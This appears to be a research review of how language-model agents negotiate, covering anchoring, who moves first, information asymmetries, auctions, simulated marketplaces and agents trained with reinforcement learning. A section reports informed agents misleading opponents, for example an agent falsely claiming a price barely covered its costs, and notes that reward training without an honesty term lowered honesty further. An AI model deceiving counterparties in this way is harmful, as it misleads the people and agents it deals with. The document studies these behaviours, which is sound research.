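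A habit of splitting the difference could produce an effect the size of the one in Oh and colleagues' table. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to make each new offer close to the average of the last two. Suppose a camera's seller opens at $130, the buyer answers $50 whatever the opening price, and both then follow this rule. The next offers are $90, $70, $80 and $75, and they settle at about $77. If the seller opens at $160, they settle at about $87. Each extra dollar in the opening price adds 33 cents to the final price, even though neither agent's estimate of the camera's value has changed.

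Bianchi and colleagues also report a result that is easier to explain by habit than by anchoring or learning. They gave some buyers a limit roughly ten times the seller's cost, which made the seller's asking price a bargain. These buyers responded by offering more than the asking price 41% of the time, compared with 11% for ordinary buyers. Telling them to be self-interested made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 acted as if it had to meet the seller in the middle, although the buyers' high limit might also have anchored their offers.

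If agents are imitating people, they do it imperfectly. Oh and colleagues describe a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and returned to $480. Human buyers rarely take back a concession like this.

Training can also teach an agent to open more aggressively. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a trained buyer that opened with a very low offer and raised it in small steps. The buyer could have paid up to $56 but settled at $30 for an item that cost the seller $23.24. This example suggests that low openings can work against a language-model seller, but it doesn't show why.

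To check whether the opening price informs or biases the buyer, researchers could tell it that a computer chose the price at random and that the price reveals nothing about the seller. A rational buyer would then ignore the price. Researchers could also test for habit by describing the same game without the language of buying and selling. If the opening number no longer had an effect, the model had probably been haggling out of habit.

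TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, has much of what such a test would need. The harshness of its simulated opponent's opening offer varies at random. The software can calculate what a perfect reasoner would believe about the opponent's limit after each offer, and the agents report their own beliefs. If a seller's high opening price raised an agent's estimate of the seller's limit by more than the calculation justified, the agent would be biased. If it raised the agent's counteroffer but not its estimate, habit would better explain the higher counteroffer.

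Zhang and colleagues did not run this comparison, but they found that frontier models' beliefs became no more accurate over ten rounds, which suggests that the agents learned little from the offers they saw. However, most of the error was about how aggressive the opponent was, and less was about the opponent's limit.

A test for anchoring would have to measure the buying agent's first counteroffer rather than the final price. The simulated seller in TERMS-Bench concedes a fraction of the distance between its last price and its limit, so a high opening price keeps its later prices high. The final price could therefore rise even if the agent ignored the opening price.

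## What an agent gains by moving first

Most experiments with agents can't show what the first move is worth, because the same side always opens. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), for example, a seller running on Gemini 3 Flash always opened with a price above the buyer's limit. Buyers running on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always closed a deal but got almost none of the surplus. The seller may have gained from opening, or these models may be poor buyers. In one run, Oh and colleagues let the buyer open, and two of three models then paid less, but they ran only ten negotiations per pair of models.

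A late-2026 study by Erdogan and colleagues is a much better test because each side opens once for every pair of limits. The ten models were Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.3 and 4.7, and four from OpenAI (GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol). Each model bargained against a copy of itself over 15 pairs of limits, five with a surplus of at most 15, five with 15 to 35 and five with more than 35. The researchers repeated this with two, four and six messages, and varied whether agents were told only their own limits, their own limits and that a profitable price existed, or both sides' limits.

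Each average for one opener therefore comes from at most 15 negotiations, each run once. The models also ran at low reasoning effort, so they may have planned ahead less than they could have.

### When the first offer is final

With two messages, the opening price is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, since no message remains for a counteroffer. The table compares the seller's average share in completed deals with what rational agents would get.

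| Agents | Messages | What both agents know | Seller's share when it opens | Seller's share when the buyer opens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | A profitable price exists | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| Rational agents | 2 | A profitable price exists | 69% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | Both limits | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | Both limits | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | Both limits | 98.7% | 17.4% |
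| Rational agents | 2, 4 or 6 | Both limits | 100% | 0% |

The rational shares in the second row assume that a seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit asks for the midpoint between its own limit and 100, the highest limit a buyer can have. Half of the possible buyers would refuse. When a buyer accepts, the surplus is between one and two times the seller's gain, so the seller's share lies between 50% and 100% and averages 69%. Learning that a profitable price exists shouldn't change what the seller asks, because it only rules out buyers who would have refused anyway.

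GPT-5.1 came very close to these figures in both roles. Some of the match may be luck, since Erdogan and colleagues chose equal numbers of small, medium and large surpluses instead of drawing them at random. An agent that aimed for about two-thirds of the surplus would produce similar averages.

When GPT-5.1 knew both limits, the opener took nearly everything, as theory predicts. With the camera's limits at $60 and $110, the seller's share would mean a price of $108.65 when the seller opens and $60.20 when the buyer does. Other models behaved similarly. The Nash score is 1 for an even split and 0 when one side takes everything. Completed deals averaged 0.02 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.06 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.24 for Claude Opus 5.5. Even 0.24 corresponds to a split of about 94 to 6, presumably in the opener's favour.

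### When the other side can answer

More messages should not help the second mover in this experiment. The opener still makes the last offer and neither side loses anything by waiting, so the second mover has no reason to expect a better offer by holding out.

Most models did not match this prediction. With both limits known, GPT-5.1's opening seller took 97.3% with two messages but only 74.5% with six. The Nash score of completed deals rose to 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5 and to 0.83 for both GPT-6 models. Deals were also more even in longer negotiations with Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

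Erdogan and colleagues describe Claude Opus 5.5 as dividing the gains symmetrically, which slightly overstates how even the deals were. A score of 0.92 means that a typical deal was split about 64 to 36, or 14 percentage points from even. This is still a striking change from the model's very lopsided two-message deals.

A general preference for fairness can't explain this change, because a model that disliked taking most of the surplus would also have made generous final offers. The models may instead have failed to plan for the deadline. In Rubinstein's game, which has no deadline, two patient bargainers split the surplus almost evenly. An agent that treated a six-message negotiation as open-ended would propose a similar split.

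GPT-5.1 seemed to respond to the deadline once it arrived. With both limits known, 17 of its 30 six-message negotiations reached a final offer in the fifth message, and in 13 of those the opener demanded more than in its previous proposal. When it was known only that a profitable price existed, 5 of 30 reached a final offer, and the opener raised its demand in two. Against other models, when GPT-5.1 opened with both limits known, it made a final offer in 70 of 90 negotiations and raised its demand in 53 of them. A rational opener would have continued to the final offer whenever the other agent held out, but GPT-5.1 often settled earlier.

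Grok 4.7 came closest to the theory. With six messages and both limits known, its sellers took 98.7% when they opened and 17.4% when they responded, so opening raised a seller's share by about 81 percentage points, compared with 42 for GPT-5.1. The most balanced offer in each Grok 4.7 negotiation had an average Nash score of 0.97, but the completed deals averaged only 0.17, probably because openers turned down the balanced offers and second movers then gave in.

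Grok 4.7's agents reached deals more often when they knew both sides' limits, but the second mover got a smaller share of the surplus. When the agents knew only that a profitable price existed, 80% of six-message negotiations succeeded, and the deals had a Nash score of 0.89. From those figures, we can infer that second movers averaged at least 26% of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero. When the agents knew both limits, every negotiation succeeded and second movers averaged about 9%.

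All of these shares come from self-play. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with each other, but they averaged those results over roles, so the experiment doesn't show how much a weak model would gain by opening against a strong one.

### Information for only one side

In theory, knowing the other side's limit in a two-message negotiation helps only the agent that names the price. Erdogan and colleagues tested this by telling one agent both limits and the other only its own. When the seller opened, informing it raised its average gain for all ten models, compared with negotiations in which both agents knew only that a profitable price existed. When the buyer opened, informing the seller left the seller's gain unchanged or lower for nine of the ten.

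A responding seller can always ignore what it knows, so it is surprising that information could make it worse off. However, the comparison also removes the buyer's knowledge that a profitable price exists. This shouldn't affect a rational buyer's offer, but it may lead a language model to offer less. An informed seller might also reject a profitable offer after seeing how much the buyer would keep. The averages don't distinguish between these explanations. In longer negotiations, the effects of informing one side varied more between models.

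### Auctions, where nobody goes first

In a separate experiment, Erdogan and colleagues removed the first move. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time, without seeing anyone else's. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, until a bid fell below the asking price. Each matched pair traded at the midpoint between their two prices.

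Revealing all the limits to everyone prevented trades. The table compares this with revealing only how the limits ranked among buyers and among sellers.

| Model | Share of possible gains, rankings only | Share of possible gains, all limits known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

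Nine of the ten models lost gains overall, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but the buyers' bids no longer reached the sellers' asking prices. Sellers asked for prices further above their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their limits in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

This is nearly the opposite of what happened in bargaining, where the same information raised Grok 4.7's deal rate from 80% to 100%. The difference probably comes from the order of moves. Suppose a camera's seller and buyer submit prices simultaneously. The seller knows that the buyer would pay $110 and asks $100, while the buyer knows that the seller would take $60 and bids $70. Each would have accepted the other's price, but there is no deal. If the seller had named $100 first, the buyer could have accepted it. Theory doesn't settle which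 price they should choose when they submit simultaneously, because any price between their limits is an equilibrium if both name it.

Informing one side had a clearer effect in auctions than in bargaining. In a smaller test with four models and 15 markets, everyone knew the rankings and knew which side had also seen the exact limits. Informing only the sellers raised the sellers' share of the realised gains for all four models, and informing only the buyers lowered it. Both sides name a price in an auction, so either side can use the information. A larger share can still mean less money if fewer trades go through.

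The order of moves matters again when traders post prices one at a time. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran auctions in which 11 buyers and 11 sellers could keep improving on the best standing price. When GPT-5.4 played every role and one side had posted the first price, the first agent to respond from the other side opened at its own limit in all but one case. In the camera example, the buyer would hear an asking price and immediately bid its limit of $110. The agents had no reason to do this, because they could have opened with a price more favorable to themselves and improved their offer later.

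Struski and colleagues call this anchoring, but an agent that opens at its own limit has not obviously been pulled towards the other side's number, because it gives up all its possible profit before the other side has asked for it. With GPT-5.4 mini, the pattern partly reversed. In some runs the first side opened at its own limit and the second side tried to make a profit. Struski and colleagues ran each model's auction only ten times, so there are few opening moves to compare.

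### Being the first of several sellers

An agent can also move first by reaching a customer before its competitors do. The gain is the sale, whatever the price. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated market built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses and messages them. The businesses' agents reply and propose orders with prices, and the customer's agent pays for one.

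One customer, for example, wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. To the customer, an order that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the food, and any other order is worth nothing. The agent should therefore look for the cheapest restaurant that meets all the requirements.

Bansal and colleagues first tested whether the order of search results mattered, using three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. A companion post, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, gives these figures for five of the models:

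| Customer's agent | Chose first proposal | Chose second | Chose third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The preference for the first proposal was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues conclude that responding first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and that businesses would gain more by replying faster than by improving their offers.

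The size of that advantage is uncertain. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only about 15 purchases. One more customer choosing the third proposal would halve Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio. If GPT-4.1's 60% means 9 purchases out of 15, an agent choosing at random would pick the first proposal at least that often about 3% of the time. Still, the preference for the first proposal is too strong and too consistent across models to be due to chance.

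Whether taking the first offer hurts customers is less clear. Bansal and colleagues don't mention a separate set of businesses for the test of proposals. If they used the same three identical businesses, an agent lost nothing by taking the first offer. The test would then show that agents favor the faster business when offers are equal, but not that they would choose a fast, expensive restaurant over a slow, cheap one.

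The other results give mixed evidence on this. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result and beat a shopper choosing at random among all suitable businesses. An agent that accepted the first proposal regardless of price should have done no better than that shopper. The agents may have compared prices in conversation and then asked only their preferred business for a proposal.

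But customers did worse when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Their total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that when agents contact more unsuitable businesses, an early proposal is more likely to be bad. The models may also have handled long lists poorly, since Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

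A seller's agent can make a similar mistake with several buyers. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, three buyers opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. An untrained seller's agent pursued the highest bidder, whose budget was $25.40, and never spoke to a buyer who could have paid $40.11. It captured 1.5% of the available surplus. After training, the agent quoted $34.99 to every buyer, waited to see who raised their bid most, and captured 84.7%.

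Newer models can compare offers when they see them together. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between hotels listed side by side and showed every choice in both orders. Five small models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time. Position affected the other 23 less, and GPT-5.4 responded more strongly to price than any other model. Like the test of search results, on which the leading 2025 models also did well, this test doesn't show whether newer models wait for a second proposal.

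The evidence on waiting is less encouraging. *CAVEAT* (2026) reviewed 200 attempts by agents to buy products online. In the failures, the agent often compared only a few visible options and settled for an acceptable product, which lets whoever controls the ranking influence the purchase. Microsoft's newer benchmark restates the earlier finding that agents took the first proposal up to 93% of the time, but it can't show whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 would do the same because it has only one seller.

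A marketplace could avoid rewarding speed by holding all proposals until a deadline and then showing them together. The results on side-by-side choices suggest that this would work for capable models. Researchers could test it by making the last proposal to arrive the cheapest, then comparing how often agents choose it when proposals are held and when they are shown as they arrive.

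## When one agent knows the other side's limit

Knowing the other side's limit has sometimes hurt language-model agents. In the 2026 experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the agent that knew the other's limit took the smaller share of the surplus, with all five models and in both roles. The knowledge should help an agent get a better price, because a seller who knows that the camera's buyer would pay $110 can turn down $85 without much fear of losing the sale.

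### Less for the informed side

The agents traded ten cheap household goods, such as rice, soap and bottled water. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave each good a price band and split it at the midpoint. They drew the seller's limit at random from the lower half and the buyer's from the upper half, so a deal was always possible. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit fell between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. The agents had up to six rounds of simultaneous offers and messages, with trades at the midpoint.

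An uninformed agent was told only a range that contained the other side's limit. An informed agent was told the exact limit and that the other side had only a range. The uninformed agent wasn't told that its opponent knew more.

Each model played both sides of 80 negotiations in each condition, and at least 97.5% ended in a deal. The table gives the seller's average share, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

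| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller does | Only the buyer does | Neither does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.1% | 28.7% | 68.2% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6% | 28.1% | 63.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.5% | 32.7% | 61.8% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.9% | 40.8% | 66.6% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.6% | 41.7% | 64.3% | 59.6% |

The agent that knew the other side's limit got the smaller share with every model. When only the seller knew the other side's limit, the seller's share minus the buyer's ranged from -0.17 for Qwen3.5-9B to -0.41 for the two Claude models. When only the buyer did, it ranged from +0.25 for GPT-5.2 to +0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

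The last column allows a comparison with negotiations in which neither side knew the other's limit. In all ten cases, an agent did worse when it alone had that information. Sellers that knew the buyer's limit, while the buyer knew only a range, got 15 to 19 percentage points less. Buyers that knew the seller's limit got 6 to 21 points less.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues call this the opposite of what game theory predicts, though they note that those predictions come from games with different rules. Theory is less clear under their own rules, because simultaneous offers allow more than one equilibrium price, as in the auctions. If a buyer who would pay $2.60 for the rice is going to bid $1.90 in the last round, a seller with a limit of $1.60 can do no better than ask $1.90 too, even if it knows the buyer's limit. So an informed agent that gets less than half of the surplus hasn't necessarily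 made a mistake.

Doing worse with the information than without it is harder to excuse. The uninformed buyer's prompt was nearly the same whether or not the seller knew the buyer's limit, so a seller that ignored the information should have done about as well as it did without it.

### How the offers moved

The rice sale below is an illustration, not one of the recorded negotiations. It applies the five models' average offers to a seller who would accept as little as $1.60 and a buyer who would pay up to $2.60. The surplus is $1.00, so each cent is 1% of it.

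| | Both know both limits | Only the seller does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer's first offer | $1.72 | $1.31 |
| Buyer's last offer | $2.08 | $1.96 |
| Seller's first offer | $2.48 | $2.42 |
| Seller's last offer | $2.05 | $1.92 |
| Price | $2.07 | $1.94 |
| Buyer's share | 53% | 66% |

A buyer who knows that the seller needs at least $1.60 opens a little above that. A buyer who knows only that the limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 opens at $1.31, which is too low for this seller to accept. The uninformed buyer then raises its offer by 65 cents and the informed buyer by 36 cents, but the uninformed buyer still finishes lower because it started so low.

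Across the five models, 66% of uninformed buyers and 71% of uninformed sellers opened beyond the other side's true limit. When both sides knew both limits, only 5% to 7% did. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that the uninformed agents anchored on their priors. "Anchored" may be the wrong word, because it is sensible to open near the favourable end of the range. The other side's limit might really be there, and an agent loses nothing if its offer is rejected with five rounds left.

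An informed seller could have done the same by opening at $2.90 and coming down slowly, since the buyer didn't know that the seller knew its limit. Instead, informed agents opened slightly less ambitiously than agents did under full information, and then conceded more. The larger concessions could have been a reaction to the opponent's very tough first offer, but the softer opening can't have been, because both sides made their first offers simultaneously.

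The two sides contribute about equally to the shift in price. In the rice sale, the buyer's last offer is 12 cents lower than under full information and the seller's is 13 cents lower. When only the buyer is informed, the buyer's last offer is 21 cents higher than under full information and the seller's is 18 cents higher.

The reason informed agents give way is less certain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that knowing a profitable deal exists makes an agent settle for one. But the uninformed agents could also work out that a deal existed, because the two ranges never overlapped. Another possibility is that an agent that knows both limits calculates the even split, $2.10 in the rice sale, and aims for it, while its opponent has no such target and starts from the edge of its range. The curse of knowledge may explain why informed people open too close to the true value, but it fits less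 well here because the prompt spelled out what the opponent didn't know.

### Weakness as strength

Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed agent's position to a commitment, an idea they take from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede, so that "weakness is often strength". He illustrated this with a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth, so the buyer's true limit falls to $16,000. A seller who sees the bet can only take that price or lose the sale.

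The seller has to see the buyer's commitment for it to work. Schelling called a commitment a needless loss of flexibility unless the other side understands it. If both bargainers commit to incompatible prices, there is no sale. He also thought that hiring an agent could help, because an agent may have instructions it can't change. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing the idea used in foreign-aid and military negotiations before he wrote it down.

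Ignorance can have a similar effect. Schelling wrote in 1960 that a player's ignorance can help that player if the opponent recognises it and takes it into account (quoted in Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011, *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*). The informed player knows that the other has no idea what a reasonable deal would be, so only the informed player can prevent a breakdown. In the same way, when two people are about to collide on a crowded street and only one is looking, that person steps aside.

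Conrads and Irlenbusch ran a bargaining experiment with students in Cologne. A proposer chose between two ways of dividing money, and a responder either accepted the choice or rejected it, leaving both with nothing. One option always paid the proposer more. Depending on a random draw, it was either good or bad for the responder, who always knew which. Responders often rejected the option that was bad for them if the proposer knew this too, but accepted almost everything if the proposer didn't know. Proposers tended to benefit from choosing not to find out, especially if the responder couldn't tell whether the ignorance was deliberate.

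*Do people make strategic commitments?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2010) reports an experiment in which a player could commit not to see the other's demand before making their own. Players made this commitment more often as they gained experience, and the division became more even.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues' design meets one of Schelling's conditions, since the informed agent learns from its prompt that its opponent is uninformed. But the uninformed agents weren't committed to anything. They demanded more but also conceded more, and in the rice sale the uninformed buyer moved further than any other agent. The uninformed sellers in an early human study by Siegel and Fouraker, which Conrads and Irlenbusch describe, seem closer to being committed. They tended to do better than informed buyers, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers' explanation was that uninformed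 people set higher targets, demanded more and conceded less.

To test whether the opponent's ignorance matters to an informed agent, experimenters could delete the sentence that tells the agent about it. If the agent then bargained harder, that would support Schelling's account. If nothing changed, the low opening offers would be enough to explain the uninformed side's part in the result.

### Misleading messages that bring no gain

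The informed agents bargained gently on price but were not candid. Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 each conversation and both sides' limits, and had it rate the informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4. A 0 is an outright lie about its limit, 1 is a misleading statement, 2 is keeping quiet about unhelpful facts, and 4 is helping the other side against its own interest. The five models averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. The uninformed agents' credulity averaged 2.25 to 2.69, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

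A second judge, GLM 5.2, gave the informed agents honesty scores of 0.91 to 1.74, still below the neutral midpoint of 2. It rated several uninformed buyers slightly below the midpoint for credulity, so the evidence that they were too trusting is weaker. One researcher also rated 20 conversations without seeing the judges' scores. Only 27% of these ratings matched GPT-5.2's exactly, but the researcher was stricter on average, so an overly harsh judge is unlikely to explain the low honesty scores.

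In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, Claude Opus 4.7 was selling a loaf of bread and would have accepted as little as $1.32. When the buyer offered $1.50, Claude replied that this barely covered its flour and time. It later said it couldn't go below $2.30 and sold the loaf at that price to the buyer, who would have paid up to $2.64.

That seller took about three-quarters of the surplus, but informed agents generally misled their opponents and still got less than half. To test the effect of conversation, Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages and let GPT-5.2's agents see only each other's offers. The informed seller's share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 32% to 41%, while the informed buyer's share barely changed, from 43% to 44%. The uninformed side did better with or without messages, so the offers alone can produce this reversal.

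The informed buyers' 43% with messages is higher than the 37% the same model got in the main experiment, so differences of a few points between conditions may be noise.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that all five models earned close to half the surplus on average, including Claude Opus 4.7, which was the least honest. This doesn't show whether dishonesty helps an agent earn more, because each model negotiated against itself and would average about half in any case.

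### Training agents to take more

Information might help an agent that had learned how to use it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with two versions of a reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO and CISPO. The model negotiated many times over the same item, and training made its more profitable behaviour more likely. Its reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, with nothing added for honesty.

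The researchers first trained the buyer against an untrained copy of the model as the seller, in negotiations where only the buyer knew both limits. In that condition, the trained buyers got the price about 45% of the surplus lower than an untrained buyer did. The table gives the buyer's share of completed deals in a separate run, where the same trained buyers negotiated under all four conditions.

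| Who knows both limits | Untrained buyer | Buyer trained with GRPO | Buyer trained with CISPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 44% | 74% | 72% |
| Only the buyer | 31% | 65% | 72% |
| Only the seller | 39% | 53% | 52% |
| Neither | 34% | 48% | 43% |

After training, buyers that knew the seller's limit gained clearly more than buyers that didn't. The off-the-shelf models had not shown this ordinary advantage of information. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the buyers had trained only with the information and may have done worse without it because the situation was unfamiliar.

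Trained sellers did not need to know the buyer's limit, because they had learned that a weak opponent gives in to high demands. With GRPO, the average price was 92% to 94% of the way from the seller's limit to the buyer's, whatever either side knew. With CISPO, it was above the buyer's limit in every condition. For the rice, a buyer with a limit of $2.60 would have paid about $2.62 when only the seller was informed. The price is the midpoint of the buyer's bid and an asking price no higher than that bid, so the buyer must have bid more than its own limit, which it knew.

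This aggression reduced the sellers' deal rate in the condition used for training, by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, prices moved in the seller's favour and fewer negotiations succeeded, which reduced the total gains by up to 14% of the surplus.

Honesty also fell, although it was not part of the reward. In the conditions used for training, the trained buyers' honesty scores dropped by about 0.35 points and the trained sellers' by 0.44 and 0.72. Some of these agents came to rely on the messages. When only the buyer was informed, removing messages cut the CISPO buyer's share from 72% to 51%, but the GRPO buyer's stayed at 65%. The CISPO seller still got its high price without messages, but its deal rate fell from 76% to 30% when only the seller was informed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found price shifts in the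 same directions for goods costing up to $10,000.

### Where information has helped

The untrained Qwen3-8B model is an exception to the reversal. Its sellers took more than half the surplus in all four conditions, including 61% when only the seller was informed. The reversal therefore doesn't occur in all language models, but it doesn't require a very large one, since it appeared in a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family.

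Other experiments have found that information helps. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) note that the Gemini 1.0 Ultra agents in Deng and colleagues' 2024 study exploited an information advantage when they bargained over a single price. In late 2026, Erdogan and colleagues found that knowing the buyer's limit helped a seller that could make a final offer. However, an informed agent that moved second could still end up with less than its uninformed opponent.

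Simultaneous offers can't fully explain the difference. In *The information advantage in two-person bargaining with incomplete information*, Seale, Daniel and Rapoport (2001) had people submit sealed bids and asking prices, a method that goes back to Chatterjee and Samuelson. The trader with the information advantage, whether buyer or seller, took an even larger share than theory predicted. In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, which also used simultaneous offers and midpoint pricing, informing only the sellers raised their share too.

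In both of those experiments, though, each bid was final. An uninformed buyer who bids $1.31 for the rice in a single sealed round will usually lose the sale, so it has to make a less extreme bid. An informed seller can judge more accurately what the buyer will pay, so information may help most when an agent has only one chance to name a price. An extreme opening may help most when the agent has several chances, because a buyer with six rounds can bid $1.31, fail, and try again.

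This would reconcile most of the results, but not those of Deng and colleagues, whose agents could haggle. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also report, without publishing figures, that alternating offers gave qualitatively similar results to simultaneous ones in preliminary experiments. If that holds up, who speaks first matters less than whether a rejected offer ends the negotiation. Running the rice sale with one, two and six rounds, using both simultaneous and alternating offers, would settle the question with fairly little compute.

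The priors may matter as much as the protocol. Splitting the price band at its midpoint gives an uninformed buyer a 90-cent range for the seller's limit, as wide as the average surplus. Uninformed agents typically opened about one-fifth of the way into the range from the favourable end. If the range had been $1.50 to $1.70, a buyer following that pattern would have opened at $1.54, still below the informed buyer's $1.72 but much closer to it than $1.31. The range was also always correct, whereas Maaravi and Levy's travellers had no idea what a taxi driver in Namibia charges, so they opened far too high and paid more as a result. Miceli-Barone and colleagues haven't yet varied the width of the range.

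Each of the five off-the-shelf models negotiated only against itself, so every informed agent faced an opponent with the same habits. An informed Claude Opus 4.7 might do better against a model that opens less aggressively, or worse against one that refuses to change its offer.

### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent can also know the opponent's priorities instead of its limit. Cosentino and colleagues had agents negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. They used Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, both 2025 models. An informed agent received a list of the other side's wishes, sorted into critical, important and flexible. In the table, a score of 0 means that an agent did no better than if it had walked away, and 1 means that it got its ideal contract. The scores are for Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations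 in each condition.

| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069, a gain too large to attribute to chance, and the gain with DeepSeek-R1 was almost the same, at 0.070. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less certain, and with DeepSeek-R1 it was only 0.016. The scores may cover only completed deals, as in the paper's other experiment. If so, counting failed negotiations as zero eliminates the buyer's gain and increases the seller's loss, because many more negotiations failed when the seller was informed.

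The agents understood what they had read. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its private reasoning and compared them with the opponent's five most important preferences. Informed buyers' accuracy passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation. That is modest for agents that had those preferences in their prompts, but it rules out the explanation that they overlooked the information.

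The car sellers tended to ask for little or nothing in return for their concessions. A shrewd seller who learned that the camera's buyer badly wanted the original lens would charge another $15 to include it. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice 63% to 91% of the time. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got prices within $1,000 of those in deals where the buyer gave way. With Qwen3-235B, whichever side alone had the list tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

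People do worse when they reveal their priorities to a selfish opponent, because the opponent demands something in return for meeting them. These buyers did no worse in their completed deals when the seller knew their priorities. The prompt may be partly responsible. It instructed informed agents to use the other side's critical items as leverage and to offer just enough for acceptance, but it also instructed every agent to treat making a deal as important and to seriously consider reasonable offers. An agent trying to follow both sets of instructions could easily become accommodating.

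The final price correlated much more strongly with the first price either side proposed than with how much the buyer or seller cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agents adjusted from an anchor instead of looking for good exchanges. As in the earlier experiments on anchoring, the agents chose their own opening prices, so the correlation can't show how much those prices affected the final price.

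Cosentino and colleagues then tried to teach the missing step by having each agent write down, before every offer, something to give up, something to demand in return, and a package combining the two. The contracts were no more efficient, and among informed Qwen3-235B agents the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance on its old car. The seller replied with an exchange that was also reasonable but cancelled the buyer's request, offering to include the accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

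## When one agent hides its demand, its cost or the quality of the good

Most of the secrets so far have been price limits. Some secrets also affect what the two sides should trade, such as a shop's expectation that it will sell 80 cameras next month, or a repairer's knowledge that a camera only needs cleaning. Hiding this kind of secret can shrink the surplus as well as change how the two sides divide it.

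### A buyer that knows its own demand

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu studied a negotiation in which the buyer knows more about demand than the seller. The buyer purchases stock from the seller and resells it for $60 a unit. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make, and unsold units are worth nothing. Neither side knows exactly how many units customers will want, but the buyer knows whether demand averages 80 units or 40. The seller knows only that the two cases are equally likely. They negotiate a contract that sets a quantity and a total payment.

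The best quantity equals average demand, because a missed sale and an unsold unit each cost $30. With high demand, the buyer should order 80 units and can expect to sell about 76, because demand sometimes falls below 80. Those sales bring in $4,561. After $2,400 in production costs, the two sides have $2,161 to share. With low demand, the best order is 40 units, which leaves $961 to share.

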